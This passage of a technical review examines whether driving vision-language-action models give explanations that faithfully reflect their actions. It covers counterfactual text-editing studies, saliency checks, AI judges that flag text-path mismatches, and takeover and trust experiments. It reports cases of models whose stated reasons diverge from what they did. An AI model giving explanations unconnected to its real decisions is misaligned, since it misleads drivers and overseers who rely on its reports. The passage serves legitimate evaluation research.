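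Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make the argument about consistency formally. On their definition, the text of a faithful model must fit the camera images, hang together from step to step and match the action. But a model can pass all of these checks while computing its action by a route that bypasses the text. The checks can therefore expose an unfaithful explanation but can't certify a faithful one. (Their definition is stricter than the one used here, and would probably reject the 85 mph message because it doesn't fit the image.)

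### Separate and joint explanations

A post-hoc method generates the explanation separately from the decision, so the explanation can include something the driving network never used. The method can also become outdated if engineers update the driving network but not the explanation software. A vision-language-action model avoids this separation by producing both the action and the explanation. Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025) claim in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* that producing both in one pass through the network "eliminates potential mismatches".

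Using one network to produce both the decision and the explanation can help the two match. If the network mistakes a shadow for a deer, the same mistake can lead it both to brake and to write "deer", which is what a faithful explanation should contain. A separate model with better vision might recognise the shadow and look for another reason for the braking. A joint network can also use its decision when producing the explanation. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that feeds the probabilities of its four possible actions into the part that selects reasons.

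The case that an explanation matches the decision is strongest when the text comes before the plan, because the text can then help produce the plan. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) presents a model that drafts a series of actions, writes about what might go wrong with them, and revises them before the car moves. The paper reports that this improved path accuracy by up to 17.6% and safety measures by 20.5%.

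None of this guarantees that the text contains the real reason for the decision. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, points out that some models derive the text and the path from the same visual features without the path depending on the text. The text can then give the wrong reason for the path.

The evidence for the joint models above also doesn't establish whether their explanations match their decisions. Patapati and colleagues measured how well their system drove, but not whether its explanations were right. Their system also includes a collision monitor that can override the network's command, in which case the text would explain an action the car didn't take. Hosseini Azad and colleagues do score the reasons, but they count an answer as correct when both the action and the reason match the dataset's labels. A model could do well on this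 score by learning which reasons usually go with stopping.

### Wrong explanations from GridDriver

GridDriver is a useful test of producing plans and explanations together because a single language model generates both. An independent reviewer compared its explanations with the camera images for 200 frames sampled from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. The explanations were fully correct in 80.0% of the frames, and the main statement was correct in 87.0%.

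Some of the errors probably come from the training data. The rule-generated sentences that the model learned from were fully correct in only 89.9% of the same frames, mostly because they left out road users. A model that imitated them perfectly would still make an error in about one frame in ten.

The audit mainly checks whether the explanations describe the scene correctly. A reviewer can tell from the images whether a pedestrian is there, but not whether the network reacted to the pedestrian. The share of faithful explanations could be well below 80% if many of the correct sentences name something that did not affect the plan. It could be above 80% if many of the errors are misperceptions that the network acted on.

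One of the team's own road recordings shows how hard these cases are to tell apart. The car slowed near a dead end created by construction work, and GridDriver attributed this to a moving vehicle, although the surrounding cars were all parked. The network may have slowed for the dead end and given the wrong reason. It may instead have misclassified a parked car as moving and slowed for that, in which case the explanation was faithful to the decision even though it was false.

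Winter and colleagues suspect that their training method teaches the model to describe actions based on the general scene without identifying what caused them. This is plausible because the training sentences describe recordings of human driving and contain no information about what GridDriver's planner responds to.

### Editing the text before the plan

Winter and colleagues also measured how strongly the text written before a plan affects the plan. They kept the images fixed, changed the text, and compared the resulting three-second path with the path produced with no text or with neutral text of the same length. They tested two versions of the model, one with a separate input for the car's own state, such as its speed, and one without.

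| Text before the plan | Change in path length | Change without vehicle-state input |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian warning, pedestrian present | −0.46 m | −0.78 m |
| Pedestrian warning, no pedestrian | −0.49 m | −0.74 m |
| "Road ahead is free", road free | +0.64 m | +0.39 m |
| "Road ahead is free", road blocked | +0.55 m | +0.21 m |
| Generic text, car moving | +0.07 m | +0.14 m |
| Generic text, car stopped | +0.96 m | +1.10 m |

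The text clearly influences the plan. But a false pedestrian warning shortened the path by about as much as a true one, so the model apparently did little to check the warning against the images. This is a problem for safety as well as for explanations, because a model that wrongly writes "Road ahead is free" may then plan to move a waiting car towards an obstacle.

The influence is small on average. Steady braking of only 0.11 metres per second squared would shorten a three-second path by 0.49 metres. A passenger would barely feel that braking, and it wouldn't save a pedestrian. The average may hide strong reactions in some frames and none in others. Part of the influence also doesn't depend on the text's meaning, since generic text lengthened a stopped car's path by almost a metre. Winter and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate explanatory sentences with starting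 to move.

The experiment therefore shows that text written before a plan can affect the plan, but the text may not contain the main reason for it, because the model also plans directly from the images.

Editing the explanation reveals even less when it comes after the plan, as on the research car, because the edit can't change a plan that is already complete. A model that responds to a warning before planning may still give a poor account of the plan afterwards, just as someone who follows instructions well may be bad at explaining their own choices.

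To test the later text, researchers have to change something that affects the plan. For example, they could erase a pedestrian from the images and see whether the plan and the sentence both change. If only the plan changes, the sentence left out something that affected it. If both change, the result is encouraging, but the plan and the sentence could still be responding to the pedestrian separately.

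### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Saliency maps need a different test because they contain no sentence to edit. In one sanity check, researchers compute the map for a trained network, replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, and compute the map again. Randomising the weights removes what the network learned about driving, so if the two maps look alike, the method can't be showing what the trained network learned. In another version, they train a network on randomly shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

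Patapati and colleagues report that many saliency maps failed such checks in a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues. A method can fail because it mostly highlights edges and strong contrasts, which are in the image regardless of how the network uses it. The resulting map may still look convincing because it can highlight a cyclist, whose edges are sharp against the road. Patapati and colleagues also cite driving research in which Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving network hadn't used.

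A sanity check is good at ruling out bad methods, but it only requires the map to change when the network changes, and a map can do that and still be wrong. The result also applies to the method in general, so a method that passes can still produce a misleading map for a particular braking manoeuvre. To test that map, engineers can cover the brightest patch and see whether the planned speed changes more than when they cover a dull patch of the same size. However, a grey square on the road may change the plan simply because it is unusual.

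### Tests of reasoning and action in other driving models

Researchers have tested several other driving models in experiments similar to the GridDriver one. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) examined four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 from the chip company Nvidia. All four write about the scene before they plan a path.

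The researchers changed a model's own text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured the average distance between the old and new paths. A model may react to any change of wording, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

**effect of meaning = change with edited text − change with paraphrase**

They also blanked the cameras to measure how much each model depends on visual input. The distances below are in metres, and the effect of the paraphrase has been subtracted from the two text columns.

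| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing the decision in it. For ORION, changing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to meaning, but its largest response to a text change was less than a fifth of the response to blanked cameras. This comparison needs care because blanking every camera is a much bigger change than rewriting one sentence.

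In a second test, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase an object the model had cited as its reason. The new text never mentioned the erased object, which is a good sign that the explanations are truthful. But the path didn't always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its path stayed about the same.

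They also checked whether the path went in the direction stated in the unedited text. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, which is no better than chance.

The Alpamayo results may look worse than they are, because the test used only the sideways position of the path's endpoint. In an example from *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left round a rubbish bin on a right-hand bend. Its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of where the car had been pointing, but relative to the lane, the car had moved about 1.5 metres to the left, as the text described. A test based on the endpoint would count this as a contradiction.

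Other tests of Alpamayo-1.5 disagree about whether its text affects its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that inserting contradictory reasons, such as one for emergency braking and one for hard acceleration, had no measurable effect on the model's path. Yu and colleagues cite another benchmark, VLADriveBench, in which the text did affect the model's actions in simulation, while ORION's text did not affect its actions. The studies used different scenes, edits and measures, so the size of the effect may depend heavily on how researchers test for it. For now, designers can't assume that the reason such a model gives is why it acted.

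Developers have tried to train models to be more consistent. According to Yu and colleagues, the training method for Alpamayo-R1 includes rewarding the model when its text and path agree. Manalu and colleagues say the version they tested had completed only the earlier, supervised stage of training, so their results don't show whether the reward works.

A model's driving can improve without its explanations improving. Foutter and colleagues compared 200 pairs of responses from Alpamayo models before and after training with rewards. The paths often improved even when the explanations stayed the same or got worse. The team then trained a model with a critic that rewards text for matching the action, fitting the images and being coherent. By their measure, its explanations were 4% more faithful than those of a model trained only to match text and action. It also responded more strongly when they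 altered scenes to include rare events.

Editing the text to see whether the path changes gives stronger evidence that the text guides the path than observing that the two change together. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers disturbed Alpamayo-R1's camera images. The model's path changed 5.3 times as much when its text also changed as when the text stayed the same. This might mean that the text guides the path, but a disturbance severe enough to change one output is also likely to change the other.

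These tests all concern cars, and their results may not carry over to drones. The same methods could work. For example, a tester could erase a mast from a drone's images and check whether both its path and its message change. But checking that the explanation is consistent with the motion would be a weaker test for a drone that hovers whenever something is wrong. It might hover because of strong wind, a lost satellite signal, a mast ahead or a possible missing person, so a wrong reason would seldom contradict its motion.

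### Catching mismatches on board

A car can't run a full set of experiments before giving an explanation, but it can check for contradictions between the text and its path. Yu and colleagues tested how well software does this, using 150 pairs of texts and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in simulation. They first judged the texts by hand and rejected 50, including 43 because the images didn't support a claim in the text. Texts about following another vehicle or keeping in lane were usually acceptable, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes were. Of the 100 acceptable texts, 26 didn't match the path.

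These rates show that a check needs to cover both the scene and the path. They don't describe ordinary driving, since the researchers chose the scenes for variety.

The researchers automated only the comparison with the path. One program used fixed rules to translate the text and the path into standard actions, then compared the actions. The others used an AI model to judge whether the text matched the path. These models did better when they also received the car's position relative to its lane, which helps to distinguish a nudge from a bend in the road. The table gives the results for the fixed rules and for three models with lane information.

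| Judge | Mismatches caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 2.1 ms |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 102 ms |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |

Jev was fast because it picks from a list of answers instead of writing text, but it would have withheld 22 good explanations to stop 23 bad ones. That may be acceptable for a passenger, since losing a good explanation does less harm than braking for no reason. DeepSeek raised fewer false alarms, but its answers would often come too late. Yu and colleagues tested recorded examples, so the alarms never affected a moving car or its messages.

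The following check is simpler because it uses data that many cars already have. It combines ideas from these studies, none of which tested the whole check.

1. **Break the sentence into claims.** "Slowing for the car pulling out on the left" contains an action, an object, a position and a movement.
2. **Compare the object with the detections saved when the car made the plan.** The record must contain a car on the left that was moving.
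3. **Compare the action with the plan.** The planned speed must fall. For a sideways movement, the software measures the path relative to the lane.
4. **Check that the object could affect the plan.** The predicted path of the other car must cross or come close to the planned one.
5. **Suppress or replace the sentence if a claim fails.** The car can remain silent or use a template that contains only the claims that passed.
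6. **Never suppress a takeover request.** If the reason fails the check, the driver still needs the tone and the words "Take over."

In the recording with the construction work, the check would have rejected GridDriver's sentence if the detector had recorded the surrounding cars as parked. The car could then have said "Slowing" or nothing. It shouldn't replace the moving vehicle in the explanation with the nearest object that fits, because that would be another guess at the cause.

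The check would still miss many errors. If the sentence and the detector rely on the same misreading of a sign, as with the 85 mph limit, they agree and the check finds nothing wrong. A separate source, such as a speed limit stored in the map, could expose that error. The check also passes a sentence that leaves out the most important reason, for example by mentioning the traffic light but not the child running towards the road.

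The check can also reject a correct sentence when the detector has missed an object that the driving network reacted to. That sentence might have been the only sign that the detector and the network disagreed, so the car should log every rejected sentence for engineers to examine.

A plan can be unsafe even when the path matches the text. Yu and colleagues judged nine of the paths for the 100 acceptable texts unsafe, and two of those nine did exactly what the text described.

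The hardest error to catch is an explanation whose facts are true and consistent but that names the wrong cause. If a car plans from a list of detected objects, a counterfactual search of its saved record can test whether the deer affected its decision. If the network plans directly from camera images, the same test requires convincingly erasing the deer from those images. Manalu and colleagues did this with image-generation software and checked the results by hand, but no car could do that while a passenger waits for an answer.

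## Testing whether the explanation helps people

An explanation can accurately reflect the vehicle's decision and still fail to help the driver, who may already have seen the hazard, or may understand the message but steer the wrong way. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare what people do with and without it.

Suppose a level 3 car is approaching a van that has stopped in its lane, while a motorcycle is coming up on the left. The driver can brake or change lanes. The car could say, "Van stopped ahead, motorcycle on the left." A test of this sentence could go as follows:

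1. **State the decision.** The driver has to choose between braking and changing lanes. In half the trials there is no motorcycle and a lorry is close behind, so changing lanes is better and drivers can't do well by always braking.
2. **Choose the comparisons.** Other drivers get no message, an alarm, or the same extra time without a reason.
3. **Set the time limit.** The car keeps moving while it speaks, and the trial ends when the driver has avoided the van or hit something.
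4. **Include faulty explanations.** Some messages put the motorcycle on the wrong side, leave it out, or come too late.
5. **Measure the outcome.** The main result is whether the driver chose correctly and hit nothing. The researchers decide this, and which trials count, before they see any data.

The sentence takes 2.8 seconds to say. If it starts ten seconds before the vehicle reaches the van, it ends just before a takeover tone that sounds with seven seconds left.

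| Group | 10 seconds before the van | 7 seconds before the van |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alarm | Nothing | Tone |
| Extra time without a reason | Chime | Tone |
| Explanation | Sentence | Tone |

The chime gives drivers the same early notice as the sentence, so a difference between those two groups comes from the sentence rather than the extra time. But a voice may attract more attention than a chime, so a fifth group could hear "Please get ready to drive the car", which is equally long but does not include the hazard.

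The share of faulty messages also affects the result. If half are wrong, drivers soon learn to ignore them all. A realistic share is better, such as one in five, the proportion of GridDriver's explanations that the reviewer found not fully correct.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | The first deliberate steering or braking | Whether the action was right |
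| Quality of control | Swerving, hard braking, distance to other vehicles | Whether a smooth manoeuvre was the right one |
| Correct choice | Braking, changing lanes or leaving the car alone | Lucky guesses and poor execution |
| Situation-awareness questions | What the driver knows about the scene | Whether the driver can use it in time |
| Workload | How demanding the task felt | Brief peaks that people forget |
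| Trust | What people think of the car | What they do when it is wrong |
| Reliance when the system is wrong | Whether people follow a mistake | Whether they also reject good advice |

The way an experiment defines takeover time can hide an effect of the explanation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites research in which drivers took about the same time to get ready in different situations, for example by putting their hands on the wheel. The reviewers suspect that this movement is largely a reflex. An experiment that measures only the time until the hands reach the wheel could therefore miss any effect on the driver's thinking.

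Several measures together assess a takeover better than one. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separates reaction time from takeover quality, which it measures with both the driver's own rating and an objective record of the driving. The rating and the record can differ, for example when a driver who never saw a motorcycle thinks the lane change went well.

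A correct choice is also harder to define when the car's advice is sometimes wrong, because a sensible decision can end badly. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, score a choice by its expected value:

**value of a choice = p × gain if the car is right + (1 − p) × gain if the car is wrong**

Suppose a car with accuracy p = 0.8 tells the driver to swerve. If swerving is worth +10 when the obstacle is real and −3 when it isn't, its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4. Staying in the lane is worth −10 when the obstacle is real and 0 when it isn't, so its expected value is −8. Swerving is therefore the better choice given what the driver knows, even if the road turns out to be empty. The gains used for scoring came from a questionnaire in which 315 people rated how good or bad various outcomes would be, so a high score means that drivers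 acted on common preferences, not necessarily that they drove safely.

Researchers can measure situation awareness by freezing the simulator and asking drivers, for example, what is in the left lane, or by asking them after the event how aware they felt. Freezing the simulator gives answers researchers can check, but it interrupts the manoeuvre. Drivers asked after the event know how it turned out, which can affect their ratings.

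Workload ratings have a similar problem with timing. In the two simulator experiments in *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), people answered the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, aloud after each takeover. *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) presents a version for automated cars, which people filled in once, after a 15-minute drive with six stages. A single rating suits comparing whole journeys, but it can't show how hard a driver had to work during a three-second spoken explanation.

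### Why more trust can do harm

*How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) links too much trust in a system to misuse and too little to disuse. Trust calibration means matching people's trust to what the system can do. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), people's judgments and their reliance should both follow the system's ability in the conditions they meet, so one overall trust score can't show whether trust is calibrated.

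In an invented example, a car makes bad plans 10% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in low sun. Its drivers accept 70% of its plans in both conditions, whether the plans are good or bad. The manufacturer then adds friendly explanations, and drivers accept 90%.

| Per 100 plans | Bad plans accepted | Good plans overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | Rises from 7 to 9 | Falls from 27 to 9 |
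| Low sun | Rises from 42 to 54 | Falls from 12 to 4 |

In clear weather, the extra trust mostly prevents needless interventions. In low sun, drivers accept 12 more bad plans, any of which could cause a crash. A good explanation would lead drivers to accept more plans in clear weather and fewer in low sun. Researchers who used a questionnaire to measure only the average rise in trust would judge the friendly explanations a success.

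*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts every car equally may happen to trust one of them the right amount, but would trust a worse car just as much. The usual test is therefore to make the system better or worse and see whether people's reliance changes with it.

Researchers also need to know who changed their mind, and in which direction. If people answer both before and after seeing the explanation, two ratios separate good reliance from bad:

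**good advice taken = wrong first answers corrected ÷ wrong first answers when the system was right**

**bad advice resisted = correct first answers kept ÷ correct first answers when the system was wrong**

Nguyen and colleagues used both ratios in their experiment on cyberattack alerts. People without explanations took good advice 35% of the time, compared with 50% for those with the dashboard and 48% with the conversation. These gains were smaller than the losses in resisting bad advice described earlier. The researchers chose alerts for which the software's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. Otherwise, people might have done well by watching the confidence figure and ignoring the explanation.

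### Wrong explanations from a car that drives well

In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), 232 people watched simulated drives online, each lasting 10 to 30 seconds. The scenes included a pedestrian stepping into the road, a flat tyre and a car that ran a red light. Each person watched nine scenes three times. Only the car's explanation, which was both spoken and displayed, changed between viewings.

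If the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the wrong reason by replacing the pedestrian with a cyclist. A third got both the action and the reason wrong: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." The researchers later removed three scenes in which the driving was imperfect, leaving 24 of 27.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
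|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Comfort in relying on it (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

People lost confidence in the driving although they watched the same good driving each time. In a real car, this could lead them to take over when they don't need to. But the loss of confidence may be justified. If an explanation describes a pedestrian as a cyclist, the car may have misread the scene, and the same error could affect its next manoeuvre. Whether people should trust the car less depends on whether the explanation and the driving use the same perception software, which viewers had no way of knowing.

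When the car stated the wrong action, confidence in its driving was 0.45 points lower if that action would have caused a crash. However, the experiment never paired a wrong action with the correct reason, so it can't separate the effect of a wrong action alone from the effect of getting both the action and the reason wrong.

The repeated viewings probably made the errors easier to spot, since people could compare the versions. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. All four measures record what people said they would do rather than their actual behavior.

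### A display that shows the car's mistake

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers had to act. Forty-eight drivers supervised a level 2 car that failed silently six times, meaning that it missed a hazard and gave no takeover request. A head-up display showed one group boxes around the objects the car had detected, a second group a green line for its planned path, a third group both, and a fourth group neither. During the failures, the hazard had no box around it or the green line ran straight through it.

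The displays therefore accurately showed how the software interpreted the road, but that interpretation was wrong. An attentive driver could use them to notice the failure, for example by seeing a pedestrian without a box.

Showing the planned path raised drivers' trust by 15.5 points, and showing the path and boxes together raised it by 20.8, on a scale where the average across all drivers was 45.7. But the type of display had no significant effect on whether drivers took over in time. Drivers trusted the car more even though it failed just as often. Some extra trust could be reasonable if the display helped drivers catch the car's mistakes, but the takeover results don't show that it did.

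Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly. All three were associated with higher ratings of situation awareness, and drivers with higher ratings took over successfully more often. But drivers gave these ratings after each event, so a success, such as avoiding a pedestrian, may have led them to rate their awareness higher. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can bias the answers.

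The experiment was also small. With 12 people per display, it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it may have missed a real benefit from the displays. The simulator paused as soon as a driver braked or turned the wheel far enough, and the researchers counted any such response within the time allowed as a success. A driver who would have swerved into another car could therefore count as having avoided the hazard.

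*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) suggests varying the quality of the advice and the quality of the driving separately, which the experiments have not done. Kaufman and colleagues tested good and bad explanations from a car that always drove well, while Wang and colleagues measured takeovers only when the car was failing. An experiment with all four combinations of good and bad explanations and driving could show whether a good explanation makes people tolerate bad driving and whether a bad one makes them interrupt good driving.

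### Explanations that come late

None of these experiments delayed the explanation. Zhang and colleagues came closest by varying how long drivers had to respond to a car's spoken suggestions about overtaking, choosing a route or avoiding a collision. With more than 3.5 seconds, drivers scored close to the best possible on the expected-value measure. With less time, they tended to make simple, cautious choices whatever the system suggested, such as always avoiding the other car.

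An explanation given in the last three seconds may therefore change little, because drivers fall back on habit. If so, a late explanation would be less useful when correct and less dangerous when wrong. To test this, researchers could play the same sentence ten, five and two seconds before the van and record how often drivers choose correctly. They would need to sound the takeover tone at the same moment every time, or they would again be measuring the effect of warning time.

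### Different people and different scenes

Kaufman and colleagues also asked people to rate how risky and how difficult each scene was. The share of people willing to rely on the car fell by about 7 percentage points for each extra point of risk on a ten-point scale, and rose by about 6 percentage points for each extra point of difficulty. People may want to keep control when they could get hurt but hand it over when they doubt their own driving. The separate estimates are uncertain because the two ratings were strongly correlated and there were only 24 scenes.

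A wrong reason lowered people's comfort more in difficult scenes and less in riskier ones, perhaps because they were already uncomfortable in the riskier scenes. A test that uses only one kind of scene could therefore overstate or understate the harm an error does.

People who already trusted self-driving cars gave higher ratings throughout, with a correlation of 0.52 between initial trust and comfort. General trust didn't change measurably during the session, even though ratings of individual videos varied widely, so a questionnaire given only before and after an experiment can miss what happens in between.

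Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (*Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024) surveyed 1,457 young adults to find out where such attitudes come from. They trained a model that sorted respondents by level of trust with 85.8% accuracy, and used SHAP to see which answers it relied on. Beliefs about the risks and benefits of self-driving cars were the strongest predictors of trust. Trust in institutions and earlier experience with the technology also helped, while personality and driving style added little.

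These predictors may not be causes. People may list more benefits because they already trust the cars. Researchers can still use the predictors to decide what to measure before an experiment. If one group happens to contain more people who think self-driving cars are dangerous, it may report less trust whatever message it hears, so researchers can balance the groups on those beliefs. Kaufman argues in his dissertation that most research treats all people and situations alike. Designers who test a message only on students risk making the same mistake.

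### From online videos to real roads

| Setting | What researchers can learn | What they can't learn about an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Online video | Whether people understand a message and what they would choose | Whether they would look up and act in time |
| Simulator | How people look, choose, steer and brake as a hazard approaches | How they would react to real danger |
| Test track | How people handle a real car, with real braking and glare | How they would react without expecting a test |
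| Public road | How people use the car over months, including misuse | What a wrong explanation would do, since testing one could kill someone |

Online videos are useful for rejecting messages, because people who misunderstand "Obstacle, left" on a screen at home are unlikely to do better at 120 km/h. A message that people understand on video still needs a test in which they have to steer. Molaei and colleagues, for instance, could measure how well people understood their explanations, but the participants couldn't intervene, so the experiment provides no evidence about takeovers.

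In a simulator, researchers can repeat a dangerous event exactly and give some drivers a wrong message. Differences in takeover time between two groups in the same simulator are more likely to carry over to the road than the times themselves. Mean takeover times in real cars ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across four manufacturers, so there is no single real-world figure to check a simulator against.

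A test track reproduces some of the conditions of real driving. Researchers can tow a soft dummy van into the car's path, with a safety driver ready to brake. Participants feel the car slow down and have to look past real reflections on the windscreen. But they know they are on a track and expect something to happen, and the safety driver has to step in before the worst outcome.

Road studies are the best way to learn what people do when nobody has told them to pay attention. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes 103 interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues with people who used Tesla's driver-assistance systems. How safe they felt often didn't match how much trust the system deserved, and some knew how to get around the check for hands on the wheel. Few people would bypass that check in a laboratory with a researcher watching. Interviews can't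 show how often drivers bypass it or whether a better explanation would stop them. Manufacturers could safely compare messages on the road, though, if they limited the test to planned takeovers that give the driver plenty of time.

### Practice and surprise

The people in a takeover experiment are usually better prepared than a driver on the road. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers practised for ten minutes and then did nine takeovers, each after only 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving. The researchers told them to take over promptly, and varied the interval at random so that drivers couldn't predict the request, whereas the requests in *Your Interface, Your Control* came at nearly fixed intervals. Wang and colleagues let drivers practise a silent failure before the six test failures.

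Without practice, differences between the effects of the messages could be hard to detect while participants are still learning to use the simulator. But someone who has taken over nine times in an hour knows what the tone means and is waiting for it, whereas a car owner may hear it once in several months, while watching a film.

Practice could make an explanation look worse or better than it is. Drivers who have learned to brake at every tone no longer need the reason, so the explanation appears useless. After hearing "Obstacle, left" ten times, they understand it at once, so it appears quicker to understand than it would be for a new owner. A wrong message early in the session can also make people doubt later, correct ones.

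The first takeover is the best evidence of how a driver reacts when surprised, so researchers should report it separately from later ones. They can also invite participants back after a month to test what they remember. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* recommends observing whether people later hand control to the car and how closely they monitor it, because this behaviour is stronger evidence than favourable ratings. It also warns that a good conversation after a driving failure could restore people's acceptance before the driving has improved.

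### How many people the test needs

Suppose half of drivers choose correctly after an alarm, and researchers want to detect a rise to 60% with an explanation. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting the rise if it is real. If each person makes one choice, each group needs:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

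Here p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.6. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01 = 384.2, which rounds up to 385 people per group. Detecting a rise to 70% would take only 91 per group, because the difference is twice as large.

Few simulator experiments can recruit 770 people, so researchers usually ask each person to make several choices. Ten choices by one person are worth less than one choice each by ten people, because a good driver tends to do well every time. If each person makes m choices, the number of people per group becomes:

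**people = 385 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m**

The symbol ρ measures how alike one person's choices are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than those of strangers, and 1 if each person always succeeds or always fails. With ρ at 0.2, the numbers are:

| Choices per person | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 385 |
| 5 | 139 |
| 10 | 108 |
| 50 | 84 |

Increasing the number of choices each person makes from one to ten reduces the number of people needed per group by 277, but increasing it from ten to fifty reduces that number by only 24 more. Each group needs at least 77 people, however many choices each person makes.

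Researchers who ignore ρ can make their results look more certain than they are. Nguyen and colleagues report a test statistic of 38.26 for resistance to bad advice, but a rough calculation for 57 people, using their published averages and spreads, gives about 10. Their test may have counted several judgments by one person as if they came from different people. A value of 10 would still be significant, so the finding probably stands, but with less certainty than the paper implies.

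If everyone tries both the alarm and the explanation, researchers can compare each person with themselves. If each person makes five choices with each message, and the explanation helps everyone about equally, 62 people in total would be enough, compared with 216 in two separate groups. This is one reason the experiments in *Your Interface, Your Control* needed only about 34 and 20 people. But people who have heard the explanation may remember what it taught them when they get the alarm, so half should start with the alarm and half with the explanation.

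Using several scenarios protects against choosing one that happens to suit the explanation, but differences between scenarios add uncertainty. If the benefit averages 10 percentage points and varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 points, an experiment with ten scenarios has a margin of error of about 9 points, however many people take part. Using forty scenarios would halve that margin, and each person could see a different ten of them.

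Measuring how people respond to faulty explanations requires a separate sample-size calculation. If each person hears ten messages and one is wrong, the study records only one response to a wrong message per person. Detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between groups in those responses takes about 385 people per group. Detecting the same difference in people's first takeover, before they have practised, also takes about 385 per group, because each person has only one first takeover.

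## Relying on explanations in safety-critical control

Whether anyone can rely on an explanation depends on what they use it for. A driver or remote supervisor can use it to decide whether to intervene. Software can use it to trigger a fallback, such as a controlled stop. A manufacturer can cite it in a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. An investigator can use it to reconstruct a crash.

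| Use | Time available | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Informing a person who may intervene | Seconds | Timed tests in which people choose better with the explanation, including tests with wrong explanations |
| Triggering a fallback | Milliseconds to seconds | How often the trigger misses a danger, how often it stops the vehicle needlessly, and its longest delay |
| Supporting a safety case | Months | Faithful explanations in all the conditions the vehicle will meet, with a limit on the error rate |
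| Reconstructing an event | Days or longer | A tamper-proof record from the time of the event, with the data behind the decision |

An explanation that satisfies a passenger may not be enough for a remote supervisor, monitoring software, a safety assessor or an investigator. Suppose a robotaxi stops and displays "Waiting for a pedestrian". The passenger only wanted to know that the car hadn't broken down. A remote supervisor also needs to know whether the pedestrian is still there and what decision the supervisor has to make. Software can't check the explanation without the pedestrian's position and the time of the detection. A safety assessor can infer almost nothing about the next thousand explanations from one correct one. An investigator needs to know when the car first detected the pedestrian.

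### How many errors each use can tolerate

A check that works well on a test set can still be a bad trigger for a fallback. When Yu and colleagues tested software that compares a car's written explanations with its path, the best judge caught 21 of 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms in the 74 cases without a mismatch. Suppose a car checks one explanation a minute for ten hours a day, and one explanation in 1,000 contradicts the path. At the same error rates, the judge would raise about 32 false alarms a day and catch a real mismatch about once every two days.

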